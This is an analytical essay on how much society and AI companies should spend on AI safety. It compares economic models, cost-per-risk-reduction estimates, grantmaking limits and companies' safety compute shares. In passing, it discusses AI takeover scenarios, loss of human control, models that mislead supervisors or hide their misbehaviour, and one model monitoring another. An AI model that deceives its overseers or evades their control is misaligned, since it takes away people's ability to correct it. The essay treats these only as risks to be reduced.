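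In Martin and Pindyck's model, benefits add up while costs multiply. Suppose preventing an AI disaster is worth 30% of consumption, and society pays to do it. If extra consumption loses value as fast as in the example, the next project would need a benefit-cost ratio above 1.43 instead of 1, with benefits and costs both measured in lost enjoyment. A government also can't simply start with the worst danger and work down the list. In another of their examples, with three disasters, the best choice is to skip the project with by far the largest surplus on its own and pay for the other two.

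None of this affects Shulman and Thornley's proposal much, because their programme costs about 0.13% of GDP a year and the ordinary test works well for a few projects of that size. The test can still fail when there are many projects. If each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, Martin and Pindyck find that society should stop after 17, having given up 23% of its consumption. The problem is more serious for Jones's 15.8% of GDP, and worse still for Growiec and Prettner's figures. A government that accepted spending on either scale could not judge its spending on pandemics or climate change separately from its spending on AI safety.

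The disasters in Martin and Pindyck's analysis make people poorer but don't kill them. In the example, preventing one disaster would be worth 33% of consumption if it were the only one, and 40% if there were a second, because people who expect to be poorer value what they have left more highly. When the dangers are deadly, a second one makes preventing the first less valuable, since someone saved from AI might die in a pandemic. Growiec and Prettner find that a constant risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

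### Spending or slowing down

*The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind Jones's 2024 article on growth and risk, doesn't include a safety budget. Society can only choose how long to use a dangerous technology. Using it for another year raises consumption by some percentage but carries some chance of killing everyone. Jones's rule is to continue as long as the gain in consumption exceeds the chance of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If consumption grows 10%, the risk is 1% and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the loss is 6%, so society should continue. At a 2% risk the loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

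As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to consumption. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If θ is 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. If θ is 2, it takes four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57% and the total risk reaches 4%.

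Jones also considers a one-time gamble when society adopts AI. With θ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth. Infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because there is a maximum to how much people can enjoy wealth. If AI brought 10% growth and also halved death rates, the limit would be 29%.

Recommended spending also depends on whether society could refuse AI. If it could, making AI safe would be worth no more than the benefits of safe AI. In Jones's case with 10% growth and θ at 2, that limit equals the value of removing a 4.9% risk, even if the actual risk is 50%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with θ above 1, the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction, but they assume that nobody can halt AI. On these assumptions, people who think governments could stop AI should set a lower ceiling on safety spending than people who think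 its arrival is inevitable.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner question whether slowing down is safer. According to Gan's summary, they find that faster technological development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1% chance of extinction every year. If progress stopped, the chance of extinction within 1,000 years would be 63%. If faster progress doubled the annual risk for 50 years and then eliminated it, the total chance would be about 10%.

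In an earlier version of that model, Aschenbrenner found that societies spend more on safety as they grow richer, so the risk first rises and then falls. Growiec and Prettner say the later version leads to an even larger long-run budget than theirs. In this version, the danger grows with consumption and shrinks as people devote more of their output to reducing it, and humanity can avoid extinction only if the share devoted to this approaches 100% fast enough. People don't have to become poorer as this happens, as long as output grows faster than the share they consume shrinks. Gan points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider only how fast technology advances. Their result therefore can't settle whether to move resources from making AI more capable to making it safer, which is what most proposals for safety spending involve.

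Gan groups the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing with work that weighs the safety gained by waiting against the dangers of waiting. Jones's equations can give a rough idea of that balance. Suppose adopting AI now carries a 1% risk of extinction, AI would raise growth to 10%, and θ is 2. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.18 percentage points. If AI would also halve death rates, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.63 points, because people whom AI would have saved die during the delay. These thresholds are calculated from Jones's model, and neither he nor Bostrom published them.

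Jones acknowledges that his paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, leaves out both delay and investment in safety. An online post that summarizes and extends the paper adds the option of a pause to his model. In August 2025 its author reported an error in the code behind the results on pauses. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Delay can also add risk. Gan distinguishes the risk that builds up each month a powerful model is in use from the risk in each step to a stronger one. Slower progress gives the first risk more time to build up and doesn't change the second, unless researchers use the extra time to make models safer.

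### The assumptions side by side

Shulman and Thornley's numbers differ from Jones's less in the value of life than in how much safety spending achieves. After allowing for a ten-year wait, Shulman and Thornley value each American life at about $3.6 million in their cautious case, and Jones uses about $6.8 million. But Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, about 22 times as much as the same money would achieve in Jones's central case. Their programme, however, covers war and disease as well as AI. Jones still recommends a far larger budget because he is looking for the best total, assumes that returns fall very slowly, and apparently counts only one year of cost. Growiec and Prettner reach even higher figures without estimating what spending can achieve.

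| Analysis | Question | Risk | Value of what is at stake | What reduces the risk | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | Is a list of measures worth its cost? | 1.85% per decade from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | $7 million per American life, discounted at 7% | $400 billion removes 0.1 points | Yes, by 1.6 to 1, with up to $10 billion for AI over ten years |
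| Jones's 2025 spending model | What is the best total for AI? | 1% in about ten years | $10 million per life | A year of GDP removes a quarter of the risk | 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing if all ten years of cost count |
| Growiec and Prettner, high risk | What is perfect safety worth? | 10% at an AI takeover | 11 years of consumption per year of life, plus 30% growth | Payment removes all of it | Up to 87.5% of consumption every year |
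| Growiec and Prettner, low risk | What is perfect safety worth? | 1% at a takeover and 1% fifty years later | As above | Payment removes all of it | Up to 25% of consumption, or 0.14% if a takeover is as unlikely as a sceptic thinks |
| Martin and Pindyck | Which disasters should society prevent? | Two certain disasters | Each halves consumption but kills nobody | 35% of consumption prevents one | Prevent one of the two |
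| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma*, θ = 2 | How much risk is growth worth? | A single gamble | Six years of consumption per year of life | Only refusing AI | Accept up to 4.9%, or 29% if AI halves death rates |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Does faster progress raise the total risk? | Some danger even if progress stops | Consumption that loses value as people get richer | Output held back from consumption | Faster progress can lower the total |
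| Bostrom | When should society deploy AI? | Danger from both deploying and waiting | – | Waiting | Depends on whether waiting gains more safety than it costs |

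## How much risk does safety spending remove?

No study has measured how much a dollar of safety spending lowers the probability of a catastrophe. The forecaster NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a proper trial would need many copies of the world, some with the spending and some without. Smaller trials are possible. For example, a fellowship that trains researchers could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. That would show whether the money produced better researchers, but someone would still have to guess how much those researchers lowered the risk.

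### The guesses that stand in for a measurement

The available estimates are easiest to compare as the cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one chance in 10,000.

In Jones's central case, removing the first 0.01 points of risk costs about $0.9 trillion, and the average cost per 0.01 points over his whole recommended budget is about $1.5 trillion. These figures follow from a curve he assumed, and he offers no data on past safety work to support that curve.

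Shulman and Thornley judge that their programme has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which implies a price of $40 billion. They think a larger effect is more likely, which would lower the price to $8 billion. Most of the money goes to biological defences, so neither figure is a price for AI safety work.

NunoSempere estimates the cost-effectiveness of AI safety research by dividing what the field has cost so far by the risk it may have removed. For example, if 2,000 people had worked in it for five years at $100,000 a year each, the field would have cost $1 billion. If they had together lowered the risk by 0.3 percentage points, each 0.01 points would have cost about $33 million. The actual estimate uses ranges: 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 a year, three to seven years, and a total effect between 0.01 and 2 points. The resulting cost per 0.01 points ranges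 from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million.

The total effect is the most uncertain of those inputs, with a highest value 200 times its lowest, and it has the least evidence behind it. NunoSempere explains the upper limit only by saying that the true figure is definitely below 5 points and that 2 seemed reasonable. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the effect could be larger and the field smaller, either of which would make reducing risk cheaper, but also that each person could cost more.

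Two other estimates come from NunoSempere's review of earlier work. In 2021 a forum researcher called Linch suggested that donors should pay between $100 million and $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed, based on a gut feeling about the grants then available. The research group Rethink Priorities used a 0.6% reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion as an illustration in a model that compares causes. NunoSempere converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per 0.01 points, which looks like a mistake. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the range should be $133 million to $333 million, because 0.6 is sixty times 0.01.

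| Estimate | Date | Method | Cost of removing 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, central case | 2025 | Assumed curve | $0.9 trillion at first, $1.5 trillion on average |
| Shulman and Thornley, all three dangers | 2025 | Judgement about a list of measures | $40 billion, or $8 billion on their preferred figure |
| Linch | 2021 | Gut feeling about available grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
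| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | Illustrative inputs to a model | $133 million to $333 million |
| NunoSempere, AI safety research | Published in 2026, written some years earlier | Cost of the field divided by a guess at its effect | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |

The highest figure in the table is more than 500,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because Jones considers extinction within about ten years, while the forum estimates mostly concern existential catastrophe within a century. This difference is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap.

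Other published prices are ceilings on what a donor should pay to reduce risk before switching to global health. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which comes to $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Another forum user arrived at $3.5 billion for the same reduction by valuing each living person at about $5,000, roughly what it costs to save a life through the best health charities. NunoSempere thinks people often confuse such ceilings with the going rate.

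NunoSempere also proposes two limits for grantmakers. If the donors concerned about existential risk spent all their money, assumed to be $3 billion to $15 billion, and this removed the entire risk, each 0.01 percentage points would cost about $5.4 million. Grantmakers should immediately fund anything at or below that price. The upper limit comes from a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for decades and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. It would cost about $3 billion per 0.01 percentage points, and a donor should reject anything more expensive. This upper limit suits a donor choosing among grants but is too strict for a government.

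If each of 330 million American lives is valued at $10 million, removing 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk is worth about $330 billion. With Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, it is worth about $65 billion. Every cost estimate in the table except Jones's is below both figures. Even if the true cost were 2,000 times NunoSempere's median, AI safety research would still be a good purchase for the US government. It is much less clear how much risk reduction the government could buy at that price.

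### Why the next dollar achieves less

The best projects tend to get money first, so a simple assumption is that each doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of total spending over a decade, starting from $1 billion, lowers the risk by 0.02 percentage points.

| Total spending over the decade | Cost of each further 0.01 points |
|---|---|
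| From $1 billion to $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| From $2 billion to $4 billion | $1 billion |
| From $16 billion to $32 billion | $8 billion |
| From $128 billion to $256 billion | $64 billion |
| From $512 billion to $1,024 billion | $256 billion |
| From $1,024 billion to $2,048 billion | $512 billion |

The 0.02 is invented, but with it, the $49 trillion in total spending that Jones recommends in his central case removes about 0.31 points of risk on the doubling curve, close to the 0.33 points in his model. The first spending differs far more, with safety almost 2,000 times cheaper on the doubling curve than in his model.

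That difference changes the best budget. If removing 0.01 points of risk is worth $330 billion, spending should stop when removing another 0.01 points costs that much, at a total of about $950 billion, or $95 billion a year. This is close to the one-third of 1% of GDP that Jones told Stanford alumni was easy to justify, though the match depends on the risk reduction assumed for each doubling of spending. If removing 0.01 points is worth $65 billion, the total falls to about $190 billion, or $19 billion a year.

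On the doubling curve, halving the effectiveness of spending halves the best budget. In Jones's full model, a similar change can cut it from trillions of dollars to zero. His quick estimate, in which 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level, behaves more like the doubling curve. If the risk is 1%, each doubling of spending then removes about 0.007 percentage points, and the best total budget is about $330 billion over the decade.

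The size of the field matters as much as the quality of its work. On the doubling curve, a dollar added to a field that has spent $1 billion does 100 times as much good as a dollar added to one that has spent $100 billion. A small field can therefore deserve much more money even if its past results are modest. But an average from when a field was small is a poor guide to what money will achieve after it has grown. This is a reason to distrust NunoSempere's $27 million as a price for today's grants.

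Returns may also rise before they fall. New researchers need people to train them, and a field with no training programme can't make good use of a large grant. Julian Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, repeats the example of a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student project that became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS had five fellows in its first full cohort and now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. The example shows how an early grant can make later ones more useful, but it doesn't give a typical return, because funders choose their successes as examples.

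### Spend now or later?

A donor can also invest the money and spend it later. Suppose the investment earns 7% a year, and there is a 10% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives before the donor has used the money. A dollar held for a year is worth $1.07 × 0.9, or about 96 cents, so waiting is slightly worse than spending now. If the yearly chance is only 2%, the dollar is worth about $1.05, so waiting is better.

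If donors spend everything at once, the field grows too fast and funds worse projects. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled this effect alongside the return donors earn on unspent capital and the research and influence that spending builds up for when transformative AI arrives. They tentatively concluded that donors should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They thought donors were spending at most 3%. Because the model assumes how much research and influence improve the odds of a good outcome, it can help donors decide when to spend but can't show that the spending is worthwhile.

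Donors have since sped up their spending. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gives two reasons in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) for spending faster: transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may follow. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. The doubling curve supports the second reason, since each dollar achieves more before a large inflow than after it.

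Even if transformative AI is close, there is a case for waiting to spend, because later researchers will be able to study more capable models and may find that some of today's work was aimed at the wrong problem. In a discussion titled *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's planning for the early arrival of transformative AI, says the field changes so fast that each cost-effectiveness estimate is less useful than it would be in global health. Committing ten years of money to a fixed plan is therefore risky, but a donor can start spending now and revise the plan every year.

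### What limits the use of money

Several grantmakers say they have more money than they can place well. Hazell, who spent two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, made a quick, low-confidence estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. He regularly saw plausible proposals wait or fail because nobody had time to assess them, and he thinks the field is far from being limited by money or ideas. Luke Muehlhauser made the same case in May 2026 in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and warned that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. In August, Coefficient Giving again named staff time as its main limit. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation expects to give $250 million in 2026 with two staff working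 on AI safety.

These accounts come from people who know the grants, but Hazell and Muehlhauser were also trying to recruit. A reader of Muehlhauser's post named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they would lack money if the only shortage was of grantmakers. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want a wider range of donors, others are waiting for a review, and some could use the money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's required return.

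The last of these matters most for a national budget. A donor with a few billion dollars may sensibly refuse a project that costs $2 billion per 0.01 points, because better ones are available. For the US government, the same project would be worth more than 30 times its cost, even on Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs. So a donor can run out of grants that meet its standard while many other projects are still worth funding for society.

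Small projects may lack money even now. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database for donors, describes a long list of independent researchers and new groups too small for the main funders. It also says outsiders can't tell whether one of them needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

Trained people are harder to add than money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Some rejected applicants doubt this, and one complained under Muehlhauser's post that organisations advertise a shortage, turn almost everyone away, and then blame a lack of funds. Both sides could be right if the shortage is of experienced people. Muehlhauser says that recent graduates have done well as grantmakers, but that his organisation can take on only so many before it needs more managers. Money can pay for training, but it takes years to turn a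 graduate into someone who can run a research team.

Spending on compute can grow faster, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more compute. But renting more processors doesn't give researchers outside an AI company access to new models the company hasn't released. Only the company, or a government with power over it, can provide that access.

The field also lacks agreement about which problems to work on. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy before it changed its name, said that hiring had limited its technical grants, but also that its searches had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. NunoSempere notes that a researcher's expected effect depends on whether their approach is sound as well as on whether it goes on to prevent a disaster. If half of the funded approaches rest on a mistaken idea of how AI will work, a larger budget for all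 of them also increases spending on the mistaken ones.

These limits can change. Coefficient Giving has cut the number of people who must approve a grant, and it approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. It has also given $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. These grants show that the field can accept large sums. It is unknown whether the field can use them to reduce risk nearly as cost-effectively as before, and quicker approval could let more weak projects through.

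### Automated safety research

If a shortage of trained people is the main limit, AI agents that do research could ease that limit, because a funder could buy research directly as compute. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in April 2026, nine agents used about $18,000 of compute to work on the alignment problem of how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. People will face a similar problem when they have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

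Each method was scored by the share of a performance gap it recovered. At 0%, the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and at 100% it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week.

This is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a safety problem that has a clear score, but weaker evidence that they make safety research cheap. NunoSempere estimates that a researcher costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year. At that rate, two researchers cost about $3,000 to $6,000 for a week, which is less than the agents' compute cost, although people at leading AI companies earn far more.

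The experiment also doesn't measure the probability of catastrophe. The agents could try a method, see its score and try again. A developer who wants to know whether a future model will deceive people has no correct answers to check against. A method might recover the whole gap in a test but fail on a model trying to mislead its supervisors. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers doesn't measure catastrophe risk either, so neither result can supply the missing figure in a budget calculation.

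If agents did make every dollar of safety research twice as productive, then on the doubling curve this would remove exactly as much additional risk as doubling the budget, or 0.02 points in the example. The best budget would stay the same, because the next dollar would still remove as much risk as before. The world would be safer for the same money, provided the agents didn't speed up work on more capable models by as much or more.

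### How spending could raise the risk

In Jones's model, more spending always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, but NunoSempere thinks the AI safety community may have done more harm than good. Warnings that AI will be powerful can attract people who want that power. People from the rationality community, an online movement with close ties to AI safety, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then drew imitators. The estimate of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion leaves out this possible harm.

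Even a moderate chance that a safety programme will raise the risk makes reducing risk more expensive. If a programme has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 0.02 points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected fall is 0.008 points. Each 0.01-point reduction then costs two and a half times as much as it would if the programme were certain to lower the risk by 0.02 points. If the two chances are equal, the programme has no expected benefit.

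NunoSempere considers several replies. Funders could favour work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, but that doesn't help if the attention itself is the danger. They could also argue that AI already has everyone's attention, so further safety work can do little extra damage by attracting more. That seems right about publicity in 2026, but it doesn't cover research that makes models more useful. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions reliably is good for safety and also makes the model easier to sell. If an AI company would have developed the technique anyway for commercial reasons, a grant for the same work does little harm or good.

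A reader of *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* suggests that before starting a career in the field, people should be able to explain how safety work has done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. Funders could ask the same of applicants. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post thinks funders should first ask this of themselves, and calls Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

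Safety spending can also backfire by giving false reassurance. In the example from Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, society should keep using AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction and stop at 2%. If the true risk is 2% but a faulty test persuades people that it is 1%, they will continue when they should stop. The test does this harm only if they would otherwise have stopped. If a company would have released its model without a test, a poor test makes the outcome no worse, and a good one could give the company a reason to hold back.

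Relabelling ordinary product work as safety spending wastes money without necessarily raising the risk. If a company moves $500 million of spam filtering and customer support tools into its safety budget, its reported safety spending rises but the risk stays the same. Anyone who later divides the fall in risk by the reported total will underestimate what safety research achieves. Some product work does reduce risk, since a fraud detection system might also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. Funders can guard against the relabelling of work that doesn't help by paying for specific results, such as a completed study or a working monitor. NunoSempere recommends estimating such intermediate results, but comparing the value of a study with that of a monitor still requires guessing how much risk each removes.

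## What share of their resources do AI companies give to safety, and what share has been proposed?

Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety work removes, so people who want AI companies to do more have usually asked for a share of the companies' resources rather than a fixed amount. Their proposals range from 5% to a third, and none is based on a calculation like those of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley.

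### The proposed shares

In a 2024 *Science* article, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan reports. This share is a rule of thumb, and it would be the same whether the chance of catastrophe were 1% or 20%. Because it includes ethical use, it is a target for safety in the broad sense.

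OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI far more capable than people. The pledged amount becomes a smaller share of the company's compute as the total grows. If the total doubled every year, it would be 10% of the stock in 2024 and about 1% in 2027. Within a year of the pledge, OpenAI had dissolved the team set up to do the work, and the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left, according to a Bloomberg column that Mint reprinted in March 2026.

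The most detailed proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in August 2026. One of its options would require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The group is confident that aggressive limits would make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. Until then, it recommends trials with a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

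The group spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and offers the 70% and 25% figures as examples. The two minimums are mainly meant to slow capability research, and the safety share gives the companies a useful way to use the compute this frees.

The same document does use a risk estimate for a different option, a monthly limit on risk. In its example, there is a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed for the 18 months after AI automates coding. The group thinks good risk limits could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says three leading companies could then each run a risk of roughly 1% a month. This is correct if the 40% covers 18 months, since three companies at 0.95% a month would reach 40% in that time. If the limits stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about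 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

A risk limit lets each company decide how much safety work it needs to stay below the limit. The AI Futures Project prefers this option in principle. But a risk limit depends on outside assessors who can estimate the risk accurately and resist pressure from the companies, whereas compute shares are easier to check.

### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the only recent figure for compute. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI systems took about 12%, though some of that may also have been safety work.

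The 6% figure is rough because, as Gan notes, it relies on best-effort labels for one week. The share could differ greatly between a week when the company tested a new model before release and a week when it trained a large model.

Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute also depends on how much goes to R&D. Gan takes some evidence from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and people who use its models for free. If paying customers took the full 27% and everything else was R&D, safety took about 4.4% of the total.

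Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. On the same assumptions, its safety compute cost about $240 million that quarter, or roughly $1 billion a year. The true cost would be lower if free users and internal use took a large part of the 73%. This estimate doesn't include salaries.

For other companies, outsiders have estimated how much compute goes to R&D but not how much of that goes to safety. The research group Epoch AI estimated that R&D made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

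Staff numbers are just as scarce. When the companies declined to provide them, the Bloomberg columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to count the people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373, about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies. Of those 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

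Glass.ai defined safety broadly, including security and protecting users' mental health. It also counted temporary research fellows, people paid through bug bounties for finding flaws, and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". These choices raise the count, but the search would have missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told the columnist that the numbers were too low, but none offered a better one. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. An undercount is plausible, but even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the true share would be only about 7%. For the share to reach a third, it would have to have missed nine out of ten.

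### Why the figures are hard to compare

The proposals and disclosures are shares of different totals, so the table converts them to common units. The conversion assumes that R&D takes 55% of a company's compute, as in Gan's reference case, except for the AI Futures Project's full proposal, which would shrink R&D to 30%. The table also treats the proposed third of R&D budgets as if those budgets were spent entirely on compute.

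| Proposal or estimate | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | 33% | 18% |
| AI Futures Project, full proposal | 83% | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, trials | 9% to 36% | 5% to 20% |
| Gan's reference case | 9% | 5% |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 3% |

The 25% minimum is more demanding than the proposal of a third, despite the smaller figure, because it would give safety five times as much compute as capability research. Anthropic would have to multiply the safety share of its R&D compute by more than five to reach a third. To reach the lowest trial minimum of 5% of all compute, it would need an increase of about half.

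Shares of staff, compute and money can also differ within one company. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on 2,000 researchers and $4 billion on the compute they use. If 200 of the researchers work on safety and use 2% of the compute, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 10% by staff, 2% by compute or 3.6% by money. Some safety projects, such as writing rules for how a model should behave, need hardly any compute. The column in Mint reports that one person was the main author of the 84-page "constitution" that guides Anthropic's models. Other projects need a lot of compute, especially when one model has to monitor another continuously.

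A company may also count monitoring of this kind as a cost of serving customers rather than as R&D. If so, it could spend far more on preventing harm than its safety research budget suggests. Figures for R&D, staff or compute also leave out the sales a company loses when it delays or restricts a release for safety. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has postponed releases, or limited who could use a model at first, so that its safety measures could keep up.

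The hardest problem is that much of the work makes models both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to do both and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate safety work from capabilities work, partly because the company knows much more about the research than the regulator.

Its solution is to require companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work.

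But publication could make the research less useful. Companies might refuse to use their latest code and methods in safety experiments if rivals could read them, and experiments on older methods may reveal less about the newest models. The group therefore suggests exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. It would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise the minimum only if the rules seemed to be working.

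### What companies could measure

In March 2026, researchers led by the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed 14 measures for tracking how far AI systems are taking over AI research (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). One of their aims is to find out whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. Several of the measures could also help establish how much companies devote to safety.

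| Measure | Use for tracking safety work | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | People assigned to safety and to capability | Companies, or outsiders using public sources |
| Distribution of compute | Compute used for each kind of work | Companies, governments in confidence, or outsiders |
| Capital share of R&D spending | Whether staff numbers still reflect the effort | Companies, or governments in confidence |
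| How researchers spend their time | Safety work inside other teams | Companies, with time-tracking software from outsiders |
| Staff surveys | Whether AI helps safety teams as much as others | Companies, with surveys that outsiders design |
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Which kind of research AI can do better | Companies |

The middle column mostly adapts the measures to a purpose Chan and colleagues didn't design them for. They stress that no single measure is reliable, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. For instance, a time survey could test Anthropic's claim that safety work is spread across its teams, which job titles and compute labels can't do.

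Even an accurate share could mislead if AI helps capability researchers more than safety researchers. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety. If AI makes capability researchers three times as productive but safety researchers only one and a half times, safety's share of the effective effort falls from 10% to about 5%, even with the same headcount. Chan and colleagues think AI could help safety researchers less, because progress in safety is harder to measure and AI systems may hide their misbehaviour.

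Companies may not want to reveal how they use their compute, since this could help their rivals. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. These totals would show whether safety's share was rising, but not which companies were responsible.

No current agreement requires such figures. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by a board committee, but Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. An auditor checking a minimum share at Anthropic would also find that the company plans its compute as a single pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

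### Gan's model of a company's compute

A larger share of compute for safety must come from either customers or capability research. Gan compares the two options by how each would hurt customers, who would get less service under the first and wait longer for stronger models under the second.

The model follows one company from the point where AI automates coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months. With the reference split of compute (50% for capability research, 5% for safety, 45% for customers), the modeled chance that people permanently lose control of AI during this transition is 75%.

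Safety research produces knowledge that lowers all later risk by the same proportion. Gan assumes that half of this learning continues even without dedicated compute, for instance because the company learns from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. At a share s, safety knowledge therefore accumulates at

½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

times its normal speed. With the 5% share, learning halves the monthly risk roughly every eight months, compared with what it would have been without the research. The table shows how larger shares shorten that time, calculated from Gan's formula.

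| Safety's share of compute | Speed of learning | Months to halve the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| 15% | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| 35% | 1.8 | 4.4 |

A regulator in the model then limits how much customers may lose. In the main case, the limit is 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share and the shares stay constant, safety can rise from 5% to 14.8% of compute while customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5% of its value because, under the model's assumptions, they give up the least valuable uses first. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%.

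Using the safety compute early lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss to customers. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually cuts that share to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Safety knowledge gained early protects against nearly all of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less, because the company has less compute at that stage and its models are weaker.

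Gan also reports a fall from 25% to 14%, but this isn't independent support for the first result. The model adds up the risk over the whole period into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

The early safety work cuts H by about 49% in both cases, which differ only in their starting point. The same cut would reduce a 1% risk to about 0.5%.

### How far to trust the result

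The AI Futures Project offered the 75% figure "for the sake of example". Gan adds the 25% as the lower end of a range and calls the results a conditional scenario, so neither figure is an estimate of the real danger.

The productivity of safety research also comes from the example. Gan sets it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But the AI Futures Project gave the 40% figure for a system of monthly risk limits, which would change much more than the timing. Gan's choice to treat it as the effect of a pause makes safety research look very effective.

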